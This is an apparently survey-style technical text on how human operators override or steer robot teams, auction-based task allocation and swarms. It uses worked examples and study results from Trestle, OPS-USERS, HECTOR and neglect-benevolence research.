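When a manual task ends, the Trestle software returns the affected controls to their earlier mode and continues with the next step. Simmons, Singh and colleagues (2007), in *Human-Robot Teams for Large-Scale Assembly*, acknowledge that this assumes the operator did the assigned task and then handed over at once. The operator may instead have given up, done additional tasks, or finished the job in a way that broke a condition the software relies on.

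Extra help from the operator can disrupt the team as much as a failure. Suppose the operator braces a node and then inserts the beam too. Insertion is still the software's next step, so it may send the arm to do it again. Or the operator may brace the node but leave it slightly rotated, so that the beam no longer fits. The Trestle software follows a fixed order of tasks and has no planner, so it can retry the insertion but cannot find another way to complete the frame from where the operator left it. Simmons and colleagues conclude that the software would have to follow the operator's actions and infer their purpose.

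They also intended to let operators change the plan without driving the robot, for example by telling the team to use a different node or to build the left side first. The software would then already have a record of what had changed when the robots resumed.

If the software's records show that the operator is better at a task, an operator who hands the task back early is likely to get it again immediately, because one more attempt barely changes the software's estimates. The records can also become misleading, because the software counts a handover as a failure for whoever gave up control and starts timing the other side from that moment. A robot that takes over a nearly finished task therefore appears much faster than it is, which distorts later decisions about who should try first.

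### Speed, reliability and workload

Sellner and colleagues compared robots working alone, an operator controlling everything by hand, and two mixed modes in which the robots and operator shared the work. In one mixed mode, the operator did another task and helped only when asked. In the other, the operator watched throughout and could step in at any time. Each run consisted of attaching one beam to two nodes.

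| Control | Success rate | Time for a successful run | Operator's workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | 75% | About 440 seconds | None |
| Mixed | Generally between the other two | At most 492 seconds on average | About half that of manual control |
| Fully manual | 96% | 729–911 seconds on average | Highest |

The difference in reliability matters more for the whole frame. If the four sides succeed or fail independently, robots working alone would complete all four without a failure about 32% of the time, compared with about 85% under manual control. In the runs that succeeded, mixed control took less than a minute longer per beam than the robots working alone, so the partners lost little time waiting during takeovers. The researchers left failed runs out of the times, which makes the less reliable arrangements look better than they were.

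The figures come from 120 runs, 24 of them autonomous, but only two operators, both members of the project. The researchers had wanted to use newcomers, but after 14 hours of training they were still three times slower than experts. People who know the software's plan are also the least likely to leave the robots in a state the software cannot handle, so the experiment hardly tests handing control back. For one of the two operators, the mode in which the robots ask for help was no more reliable than the robots alone, since it can help only when the robots notice that something is wrong.

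Simmons and colleagues later wrote that operators who only answered requests had a much lower workload than those who watched constantly. The 2006 results support this for one operator, but the other operator found the requests frustrating and reported a high workload. Two other publications from the project, *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005) and *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006), also report that mixed control has most of the speed of autonomy and most of the reliability of manual control.

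### Helping a robot or borrowing it

The Trestle operators took over a robot to do the job it already had. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, compared this with taking a robot away for something else, using simulated teams that clean up a nuclear site. They call the first case collaboration and the second intervention. Some teams had a central planner, while in others the robots bid for tasks. Each combination ran 40 times, with these average completion times in seconds:

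| Robots | Planner: no human | Planner: collaboration | Planner: intervention | Bidding: no human | Bidding: collaboration | Bidding: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 274 | 247 | 316 | 252 | 246 | 343 |
| 6 | 251 | 222 | 301 | 244 | 217 | 290 |
| 8 | 244 | 230 | 272 | 240 | 226 | 283 |
| 10 | 236 | 212 | 263 | 244 | 219 | 260 |

These times are apparently totals for a run of nine requests, since a single request had a limit of 60 seconds. For every team size, collaboration shortened the total (by 21 seconds on average) and intervention lengthened it (by 43 seconds on average).

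The direction of both effects follows from the model. A robot's chance of failing a task is (R + H)/200, where R is its accumulated radiation dose and H is the task's difficulty. Collaboration divides H by three. With a dose of 20 and a difficulty of 60, this lowers the chance of failure from 40% to 20%, so fewer attempts have to be repeated. In the model, a person is no slower than a robot, although full manual control in Trestle took 1.5 to 2 times as long. In this example, a person who took more than a third longer per attempt would cancel the time saved by fewer repeats.

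When an operator takes control of a robot, its assigned task fails by definition, and the team has to reassign it. Intervention added about nine failed tasks per run. Only seven of the nine requests could succeed, because the other two had no plan. If the operator takes one robot during each of those seven, about seven of the extra failures follow from the definition alone.

Intervention delayed larger teams less. In the bidding teams, it added 92 seconds with four robots but only 16 with ten, because more robots were available to take over the abandoned task. With a central planner, the delay fell from 42 to 27 seconds. The simulated robots do not hold anything for one another, so the simulation is weak evidence about a team like Trestle's, where no robot has a substitute.

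Bolarinwa and colleagues advise designers to avoid human intervention if they can. But their model includes the loss of the task the robot abandons, but not the value of the task the operator wanted done. By that measure, sending the scout to look for a missing person would count only as a failed survey, even if the scout found the person.

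## Reassigning one vehicle in a shared schedule

When an operator reassigns a robot, its teammates have to work out who will do the job it left. Teams of drones, boats and ground vehicles can decide this by auction, where software on each vehicle bids for the tasks it does best. An order to one vehicle then affects the others' bids, because the best tasks for them depend on which tasks that vehicle has taken.

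### How vehicles divide tasks by auction

Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle keeps its own list of the highest bid it knows of for every task, and of the vehicle that made it. Two steps alternate:

1. Each vehicle builds a bundle, an ordered set of tasks it wants to do. It keeps adding the task that would most increase the value of its own plan, and bids the amount of that increase. It skips any task for which it knows of a higher bid.
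2. Neighbouring vehicles exchange their lists, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task removes it from its bundle, along with every task it added afterwards.

The vehicles repeat these steps until no task changes hands.

A vehicle that loses a task also gives up its later tasks, because it calculated its bids on them assuming it would do the earlier one. Losing one task can therefore reopen the bidding on several others. Suppose a task is worth 10 points, minus one for every minute before a vehicle arrives. A vehicle with another stop to make first would arrive after four minutes, so it bids 6. If it loses the first stop, it can arrive after two minutes and should bid 8.

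Cummings and colleagues explain that the vehicles can divide the work by exchanging only bids, without knowing one another's positions or routes. The vehicles will reach a plan without conflicts as long as each one's messages can reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries. In the researchers' simulation, four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second.

### Pinning one vehicle to a task

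Suppose three vehicles have to divide three tasks, one each. Their scores are:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Vehicle 2 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Vehicle 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Vehicles 1 and 2 bid on A, and vehicle 1 wins with 10 against 8. Vehicle 3 would score 6 on either B or C and happens to bid on B. In the next round, vehicle 2 bids 7 on B and takes it from vehicle 3, which then gets C unopposed. The total score is 23, the highest possible.

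The operator now assigns vehicle 1 to C regardless of the bids. If the order bypasses the auction, the other vehicles' lists still show vehicle 1's bid of 10 on A. Vehicle 2 could bid only 8 on A, so it stays with B. Vehicle 3 stays with C, where vehicle 1 is also heading. If vehicle 1 instead withdraws its old bid and the team reopens the bidding with C closed, vehicle 2 takes A and vehicle 3 takes B.

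| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | A (10) | B (7) | C (6) | 23 |
| Teammates keep their tasks | C (3) | B (7) | C (6) | 13 |
| Teammates bid again | C (3) | A (8) | B (6) | 17 |

In the second row, nobody does A, and C counts only once, at the better score.

The order lowers the total by 6, and the outdated lists lower it by another 4. The operator may have a good reason to accept the first loss. For example, vehicle 1 may carry the only camera that can see through the smoke at C, so its true score there is much higher than 3. The order is worthwhile if that score is above 9 when the teammates bid again, or above 16 when they keep their tasks.

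Bidding again also disrupts both teammates, who change tasks even though the order concerned neither of them. Vehicle 2 may be about to reach B when it turns around for A. If the two changes together waste more than 4 points' worth of work, a complete rebid is worse than leaving the schedule alone.

The auction also has to treat the operator's order as fixed. If vehicle 1 enters its usual bid of 3 on C, vehicle 3 wins the task with a bid of 6, which reverses the operator's order. A designer could prevent this by giving vehicle 1 an unbeatable bid on C. Its teammates' programs would then need no special rule for overrides, since they already handle losing a task.

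Researchers have extended the algorithm in two ways that matter for overrides. *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Buckman, 2018) adapts it for teams that must fit a new task into an existing allocation. A team whose operator has just freed task A is in nearly the same position.

In *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, Whitten, Choi and colleagues let the value of one task depend on whether, or when, another is done. The flood delivery is such a task, because it is worthless without a survey. In their version, vehicles can bid optimistically or pessimistically. An optimistic carrier would bid on the delivery expecting another drone to do the survey, while a pessimistic one would wait until a drone had taken the survey. If the operator then sends the scout elsewhere, either carrier may be left with a delivery that has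 lost its value, even though no other drone has outbid the carrier.

### Steering a team through its task list

Cummings and colleagues used this auction in their search experiment, in which operators changed the team's task list instead of steering individual vehicles. The simulator, OPS-USERS, had a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone.

The vehicles shared their positions, planned paths and target sightings every second, and could swap tasks without asking. A vehicle with spare time before its next task could search for new targets. If the radio link to the operator failed, the team continued with the last approved list.

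Operators could also try out a change before making it. A comparison screen showed the current schedule, the planner's proposed schedule and a working copy. To add a task, an operator dragged it into the working copy, and the planner recalculated. The screen then showed how much ground the team would search and what share of its high-, medium- and low-priority tasks it would complete. If the team lacked the time or fuel, or had more urgent work, the planner rejected the task. Without the preview, an operator who pins vehicle 1 to C finds out only later that A has been left undone.

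Each of the 31 participants controlled the team for three ten-minute sessions. A green button and a sound signaled that a better schedule was available, every 30, 45 or 120 seconds depending on the session. The software could find an improvement about every ten seconds, but the researchers held improvements back to keep the intervals constant. Participants could also replan whenever they liked.

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans performed worse, increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Participants chose their own habits, so these results do not prove that the extra replans caused all of the harm. Poor performance was also linked to a negative attitude towards drones, while people with video game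 experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and get better results.

Clare (2010) reports in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that about 35% of participants were frustrated by the planner. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do", and others did not understand what it was doing. Such users may well keep replanning in the hope of getting a schedule they like better.

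### The nine who kept to the schedule

Cummings and colleagues report that the nine participants who reviewed plans when prompted found up to 50% more targets than one person who completed 27 sessions, accepted every plan and never added a search.

The nine found over 20% more targets at every prompting interval. They also covered up to 30% more ground when the prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds. At 120 seconds, the ground covered did not differ significantly, so their advantage at that interval came from choosing better places to search. They were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies found performance can drop.

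The researchers identified the nine only after the experiment, by sorting all the participants statistically according to their behaviour, which weakens the comparison.

Comparing the nine with only one person matters less because that person made almost no planning decisions and mainly stood in for the planner working alone. But the nine both altered plans and could add searches, and the experiment does not show which difference helped more.

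### How often to replan

When the obedient operator was in charge, the team covered more ground if the intervals between plans were longer. Cummings and colleagues think this is because longer intervals gave the vehicles more time to search. A new tracking or attack task had to wait until the operator approved the next plan, and the vehicles kept searching in the meantime.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let 29 people set the interval between prompts to anywhere from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. The interval again started at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. People changed the setting in 54 of 87 sessions, most often when it started at 120 seconds, which many found too long.

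Teams found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the prompts started at 30-second intervals. They destroyed the largest number of hostile targets when the prompts started at 45-second intervals. People replanned about equally often whichever interval they started with, so the number of replans cannot explain these differences. The early prompts may have distracted people, or the scenarios may have varied in difficulty.

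Another paper on adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* by Maere, Clare and Cummings, links more replanning to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. The best interval between prompts therefore depends on the mission, because a team that has to follow moving targets needs more stable schedules than one that has to react to each new target.

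The same trade-off applies to repeated overrides. If the operator pins vehicle 1 to C and releases it a minute later, the value of the best plan drops from 23 to 17 and returns to 23, and both teammates change tasks twice. They may spend more time travelling than working. A designer could limit this by having teammates switch only when the expected gain exceeds the work they would waste. When an order is needed to make an aircraft safe, the operator cannot wait for a convenient moment, so only the teammates' response can be delayed.

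### Goals or orders to single vehicles

Suppose the operator in the worked example wants vehicle 1 at C only because C has become more urgent. Doubling the value of C would raise the three vehicles' scores for it to 6, 4 and 12. The auction would then produce the same plan as before, because vehicle 3 already has C and still scores highest for it. Pinning vehicle 1 to C would instead send all three vehicles to new tasks if the others bid again.

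When an operator specifies only a goal, the planning software chooses the vehicle using up-to-date positions and fuel levels, and it changes an assignment only if it finds a better one. The goal also goes through the shared task list, so no vehicle is left with an outdated bid. If the operator instead orders one vehicle to do a task, that part of the plan is fixed in advance and the other vehicles have to work around it.

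Operators also have less to do when they direct vehicles by setting goals. Cummings and colleagues argue that one person can control several vehicles effectively only this way. Managing vehicles one by one also requires the operator to foresee how each change will affect later events, which is difficult even when the vehicles work independently.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four drones with separate targets and set arrival times. One version of the software warned when several drones would need the operator at once and recommended postponing an arrival. Following the advice removed that conflict but could create another later. People using this version became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. The drones' tasks were independent, but all four needed the same operator's attention, so changing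 one drone's schedule could create a conflict with another's.

Changing goals works less well when the operator knows something about a particular vehicle. Raising the priority of C would not send the smoke camera there, because the auction would still assign C to vehicle 3. The operator could instead correct vehicle 1's score for C, say from 3 to 12. Vehicle 1 would then bid on C, vehicle 2 would take A and vehicle 3 would take B, for a total of 26. The pin produces the same assignment after a rebid, but the corrected score also gives the planner the reason for the assignment, so the planner can change it if the smoke clears.

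Many planners do not allow such corrections. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planners typically judge plans only by factors and weights their designers chose beforehand. In his thesis, Clare tested a version of OPS-USERS that let 30 people change the planner's objectives during the mission, choosing either one objective or several with equal weight.

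Letting operators choose one objective or several did not significantly change the team's overall performance or the operators' workload compared with fixed objectives. Operators felt most confident when they could choose several. Choosing only one helped with individual aims, such as finding new targets, but it also led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission. A bad goal can therefore do more damage than a bad order, because it affects every vehicle on the team.

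None of these experiments had people steer the same team on the same mission using both methods, and no such comparison seems to exist. The case for goals therefore rests on how the planners work and on the good results some people had with them. A proper test would give operators the same information under both methods and count how many teammates changed tasks and how much work the team completed.

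### Moving one robot in a fleet of 80

More recent software accepts both goals and orders to single robots. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for large fleets that lets the operator add or cancel a mission, change its priority or deadline, or assign particular robots to it. Assigning particular robots resembles the pin in the worked example, but the request goes through the planner.

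HECTOR plans in layers. It first divides missions into tasks and decides how many teams to form and what abilities each needs. It then chooses robots for the teams, and each team divides its task into smaller jobs. When an operator assigns a robot to a mission, the planner keeps that assignment fixed and recalculates the teams around it. Designers can also limit how many robots may change teams in response, which addresses the problem of vehicles 2 and 3 both having to move.

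In a simulated mission with 80 robots, the operator made all four kinds of request. One request moved a robot to a delivery team to help with three of the team's 18 stops. The fleet replanned 12 times during the three-minute mission, taking 0.36 seconds on average and 0.87 seconds at most. Some replans followed new missions or finished tasks, and the researchers do not give separate times for each kind of request. With 170 robots, the longest replan took 1.65 seconds.

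The operator raised the priority of one task but also assigned ten robots to another, which left too few robots of the right type for the urgent task. HECTOR displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which request to follow, and the operator chose the urgent task. A planner that followed the more recent request might have left the urgent task without enough robots, and the operator might not have noticed.

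The speed comes mostly from planning only a few tasks ahead. Wang and colleagues compared HECTOR with eight other planners on a mission with 80 robots and 30 tasks. In this selection of their results, response time runs from the release of a mission to its completion:

| Planner | Average planning time | Longest planning time | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HECTOR, six tasks ahead | 0.46 s | 0.76 s | 34.6 s |
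| HECTOR, all known tasks | 53.4 s | 415.8 s | 77.1 s |
| HECTOR, one task per team | 0.31 s | 0.56 s | 115.6 s |
| Hulk, a 2025 fleet planner | 4.66 s | 7.59 s | 40.5 s |
| One large optimisation for all robots | 90.3 s | 144.0 s | 99.1 s |

After an override, a fleet that takes 90 seconds to replan will either follow its old plan or stand still for that long. Planning one task at a time is fastest but produces poor schedules in which robots travel too much. The ideal number of tasks to plan ahead falls in a narrow range. HECTOR took an average of 0.25 seconds to replan when planning four tasks ahead, but 2.22 seconds when planning eight.

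The travel caused by a reassignment can take far longer than the planning. At their top speed of 2.5 metres per second, the robots need 104 seconds to cross the 260-metre area. Message delays can also slow the team. In one test, delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds led a team chasing moving targets to group its robots quite differently, and the job took 41.2 seconds instead of 31.0.

These results all come from simulations without outside participants. Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the fleet responded to requests, but not whether the requests improved the mission. HECTOR therefore shows that a team can update its schedule around an override almost at once, which removes the loss from outdated assignments. Like the rebid in the worked example, updating the schedule cannot remove the loss from a bad order.

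In HECTOR, robots that have started a task also normally finish it before the planner gives them another, so one request does not break up a team in the middle of a job. This would suit an operator who wants to borrow a scout for the next survey, but not one who has to clear the airspace for a helicopter, because the scout would finish its current survey first. An emergency stop would have to take effect immediately and alert the planner at the same time, so that the rest of the fleet could start replanning while the scout was still leaving the area.

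## Steering one robot in a swarm

When an operator stops one robot in a fleet like HECTOR's, the planner can find new work for the rest. A swarm has no planner, and its behaviour arises from many robots each reacting to their neighbours. When an operator overrides one robot, its neighbours react to it as they would to any other, their own neighbours react to them, and the change spreads.

### How one drone moves nine others

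Many swarms settle on a common direction, height or meeting place through a consensus rule. Each robot repeatedly moves its own value a little towards the values of its neighbours:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + ε · Σⱼ (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t))

Here xᵢ is robot i's value, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and ε sets how far the robot moves in each step.

Suppose ten drones are hovering at 100 m. Each can sense all the others, a step takes one second and ε is 0.01. The operator quickly flies one drone up to 200 m and lets go. In the next second, the other nine rise by 1 m each and the tenth drops by 9 m. The average height stays at 110 m, and all ten drones settle there. The gap between the tenth drone and the others shrinks by 10% a second and is below a metre after 44 seconds. The group does not go back to 100 m, because no drone has 100 m stored as its intended height.

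If the operator holds the drone at 200 m instead, it still attracts the other nine but no longer moves towards them. The gap shrinks by only 1% a second, a tenth of the usual rate, but it keeps shrinking until all ten drones are at 200 m. The nine pass 150 m after 69 seconds. If the operator releases the drone then, the group settles at 155 m, so the effect of an override depends on how long it lasts as well as how far it moves the robot.

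The recalled scout did harm because its teammates didn't respond to its recall, whereas neighbours in a swarm may respond too readily. They cannot detect that a person is holding the tenth drone, and they would climb in the same way if its controls had jammed at 200 m.

### Losing the link between two groups

Most swarm robots sense only the robots near them, which slows agreement. How fast a group agrees depends on its algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix (the Laplacian) that records which robots are neighbours. This value is 10 for ten drones that all sense one another, about 0.1 for ten drones in a line that each sense only the drones next to them, and 0 for a group that has split. The line therefore takes about a hundred times as long to agree as the fully connected group.

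Moving one robot out of range can split a swarm into disconnected groups. Suppose four drones hover in the west and four in the east, with a ninth between them that both groups can sense. If the operator sends the ninth drone away, the two groups are no longer connected. If the operator then raises one western drone from 100 m to 200 m and releases it, the western group settles at 125 m while the eastern group stays at 100 m. Removing a drone from the edge of either group would not have split the swarm.

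Software can prevent a split by blocking any movement that would break a communication link, but this can also stop a robot before it reaches the operator's chosen destination. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues used this rule in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013), a study of simulated swarms that collect information. Operators could choose how many links to protect. Protecting only the minimum needed to connect every robot left the swarm the most freedom to move. A robot that lost contact with the base station disappeared from the operator's screen and wandered at random.

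### Leaving the swarm alone between commands

An operator can also disturb a swarm by giving the next command too soon. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied this effect, which they call neglect benevolence, in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. A swarm may do better if the operator waits for the robots to settle after one command before giving another. The older idea of neglect tolerance applies to independent robots and measures how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops.

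In one experiment, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a field 100 metres square to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found little. Operators could stop the robots, give all of them a new heading or switch on spacing rules. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected the error every two seconds by averaging its heading with its neighbours'. Every new heading command brought back the errors, and the robots needed several rounds of averaging to remove them.

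Each person did the task three times, once with no delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

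The delay made people wait to see what a command had done, and the swarm stayed better connected, but people found significantly fewer targets. With the prediction, people gave about a third fewer commands than without a delay, and the number of targets they found was not significantly different. The experiment is good evidence that waiting keeps a swarm together, but it doesn't show that waiting helps people find more targets.

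Operators also differed in how often they used the spacing rules, which push robots apart when they are closer than 1.5 metres and pull them together when they are more than 3 metres apart. Operators who often switched these rules on had better-connected swarms but larger heading errors. Those who rarely did so covered less ground, but their robots agreed on a heading more often. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (2012), by the same researchers, calls the two strategies equally successful.

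Frequent replanning caused similar trouble for the vehicle teams that shared a schedule, but a swarm has no schedule the operator could check to see when the last change is complete.

### Finding the best moment

Two years later, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. The definition requires a model of how the swarm moves, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, a new goal, and a single human input that directs the swarm to that goal. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if giving the input in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

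If the measure is time, the total for an input given at moment t is:

total(t) = t + R(x(t))

x(t) is the state the swarm has reached by then under its first command, and R is the time it needs to get from there to the new goal. Waiting helps as long as R falls faster than time passes. To find the best moment, the algorithm computes how long the swarm would take to converge if the input came at different times.

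The nine drones drifting towards the held drone at 200 m can illustrate this. Suppose that, just after the drift begins, the operator decides that the whole group should be at 150 m. The operator can bring the held drone down to 150 m at once or leave it at 200 m for a while. Ignoring the time the held drone needs to descend, the others come within a metre of 150 m after these times:

| Operator moves the held drone to 150 m | Others are within a metre of 150 m |
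|---|---|
| At once | After 390 seconds |
| After 68 seconds | After 68 seconds |
| After 120 seconds | After 419 seconds |

Under the consensus rule, drones move faster the further they are from their neighbours. The drone at 200 m therefore pulls the others to 150 m faster than a drone at 150 m would, because the pull of a drone at 150 m weakens as they approach. But if the operator leaves the drone at 200 m too long, the others overshoot 150 m and have to come back down.

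Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems. In the lecture slides *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems, which change according to a fixed linear rule and settle if left alone. The result guarantees only that waiting to intervene helps in some states. It also assumes that the rule stays the same, whereas the links in a real swarm change as robots move in and out of range.

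In a demonstration in the slides, robots change formation. An input at 10.0 seconds was too early, and the best time was 20.6 seconds. In another example, an immediate input split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all the robots reached it when the input came later. Some deadlines can be met only by delaying the input. In a poster, Thome describes using the method on TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, as they move from a square formation to a line.

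An operator in the field will rarely have an exact model. The survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether the swarm is ready using three measures: the time since the last command, how accurately the robots follow their heading and how closely they keep together.

### Can people judge the timing?

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had participants choose when to redirect a swarm that was still moving into one formation so that it would form another, and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to come close to the best moment, and they did better with displays that made the values the robots were agreeing on easier to see. Sycara explains that people need such help because they recognise a group mainly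 by its members moving together, and robots that are changing formation often move in different directions.

*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, reports that when people mistimed the input, they almost always gave it too early. The paper's own experiment tested a planning aid. Twenty-one people guided ten simulated robots past obstacles by writing a sequence of behaviours, such as "flock north" or "move together", with a duration for each. Eleven of them could enter only the durations and let the software choose the behaviours.

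People with access to the aid did not find significantly shorter paths, and they used it for only about a quarter of their sequences. The aid took up to eight seconds to respond and sometimes led the robots to a dead end behind an obstacle. It also left users to choose the durations, so it did little to correct their tendency to switch too early.

### Steering one robot without seeing the rest

In most of these experiments, the operator could see the whole swarm. Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues removed that view in *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (2016). They simulated 25 small robots that had to gather in one cluster, in an arena where two walls blocked their view of one another. The operator could connect to one randomly chosen robot at a time, see through its camera or read its other sensors, and drive it. The operator could also change that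 robot's program, and the change spread to every robot in its local network. One program made robots gather, and another made them follow a robot they could see.

Each trial lasted ten minutes. The score was the share of robots in the largest cluster at the end:

| Operator | Robots in the largest cluster |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Untrained, never saw the whole arena | 45%, 53% and 51% in three trials |
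| Untrained, saw the whole arena in the first trial only | 90%, then 49% and 59% |
| Trained for an hour | 69%, 65% and 57% |
| Experts from the development team | 76%, 80% and 99% |

The 90% result shows that steering one robot at a time can work if the operator knows where the others are. Without that information, untrained people did no better than a program that issued random commands in typical proportions. In their last trial, their swarms did slightly but significantly better than swarms with no operator, so occasional disturbances may help a swarm stuck behind walls, whatever the operator intends.

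The experts waited 43 seconds on average before doing anything, compared with 3 to 12 seconds for the other groups. By then the robots had begun to form small clusters, which are easier to lead than scattered individuals. Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues interpret this as learned neglect benevolence. However, there were only three experts. They also checked the sensors more and drove the robots less than untrained people did, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of waiting from that of knowing more about the swarm.

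### Where doing nothing would have been better

The information-collecting missions of Kolling and colleagues are the clearest case of operators harming a swarm. Thirty-two operators controlled swarms of 50 to 200 robots in five-minute missions. People appeared at random places on a map, and the robots had to observe them and send the information back before it lost its value. Much of the difficulty was spreading the robots out far enough to find everyone while keeping them in contact with the base station.

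Some participants selected a group of robots with the mouse and gave them a command, which they followed until they received another. Others placed beacons on the map, and each beacon changed the behaviour of every robot that came into its range. The researchers also ran the missions with five autonomous programs. In the simplest, the robots moved at random and turned whenever they hit something, as they would have done if the operator had never intervened.

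With 100 robots, the swarms collected these average shares of the available information:

| Map | Selecting robots | Placing beacons | Random motion | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 49.0% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Two rooms | 37.5% | 32.8% | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| Scattered obstacles | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.6% | 60.4% |
| Corridors and rooms | 35.4% | 30.3% | 29.1% | 42.1% |
| Obstacles and rooms, no map in advance | 36.5% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 61.2% |

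In the open field and the two rooms, operators would have done better to leave the robots alone. On the other three maps, their results did not differ significantly from those of random motion. The researchers had designed the best programs for this mission, which gave those programs an unfair advantage that random motion did not have.

Part of the problem was that each command changed the behaviour of many robots, about 10 on average with selection and about 30 with beacons. In the beacon group, missions in which each command affected more robots tended to score lower (correlation −0.45). Operators did not give more commands to larger swarms, so each command affected more robots and was less precise. On the two maps where the researchers varied swarm size, both methods did at least as well as random motion with 50 robots, but worse with 150 or 200. The autonomous programs did about equally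 well at every size.

The participants had only 25 minutes of practice. An experienced operator who had helped build the system collected 72% in the open field by selecting robots, more than random motion did and almost as much as the best program. The results therefore show how novices affect a swarm that already works well, not the limit of what people can achieve.

### The operator as a single point of failure

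A swarm can usually lose any one robot and carry on. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, argue that a central operator takes away this advantage. If every robot obeys one person, the whole swarm depends on that person being attentive, well informed and honest. They hypothesize that a swarm becomes less fault-tolerant as its operator's influence grows, but they did not measure this.

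In the researchers' simulations, 100 robots modelled on honeybees searched for the best site for a new base. The robots usually found it, but in two of ten environments most of them settled for a worse site that was closer or easier to reach. The researchers therefore recommend shared control rather than keeping people out, with the swarm treating human input as one more piece of information. For example, the operator can place a beacon that attracts robots, but each robot has some chance of ignoring it, the beacon expires, and the operator has to wait before placing another.

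Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall tested how strong such beacons should be in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (2019). A weak beacon attracted only robots that were already exploring nearby, while a strong one also drew robots from the base. They first used a scripted operator that kept placing beacons on one site, whatever the robots reported. Strong beacons could make the swarm choose any site, however bad. When traps unknown to the operator surrounded the best site, the swarm lost at least 80% of its robots with strong beacons, compared with at most 21% with weak ones.

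They then tested 36 people with the strong type. A third could have eight beacons in place at once and a third could have only one. The rest could also have only one, and software limited how many robots would answer its call. Each person completed three runs, one with accurate information about the sites, one with the best site missing from the map and one with mostly wrong ratings. The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site:

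| Operator's influence | Accurate map | Best site missing | Wrong ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight beacons | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 69% |
| One beacon | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 61% |
| One beacon, limited response | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 50% |

Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 34% of simulations. People improved on that rate overall, but not when the best site was missing and they had only one beacon. The limiting software had helped scripted operators but was the least successful option with people.

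These results weaken the argument that an attentive operator is a single point of failure. Unlike the most stubborn script, people could use the robots' reports to correct a bad map, and more beacons let them check more sites. But more beacons also let them interfere too much. The swarm failed to decide in time in 7 of the 36 runs with eight beacons, compared with 1 of 36 with one beacon. Ashcraft and colleagues observed that some operators kept placing beacons, which kept the robots from agreeing. With only 12 runs in each condition, the exact ranking is uncertain, but the best amount of influence clearly depended on the quality of the operator's information.

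### Choosing a few leaders

An operator can also influence a swarm by steering a few robots as leaders. Crandall and colleagues call this control by association. The other robots keep following their local rules, so they can still avoid obstacles and one another. The operator's influence depends largely on the number of leaders. If the operator holds three of the ten fully connected drones at 200 m, the other seven close 3% of the gap each second and pass 150 m after 23 seconds, compared with 69 seconds when the operator holds only one.

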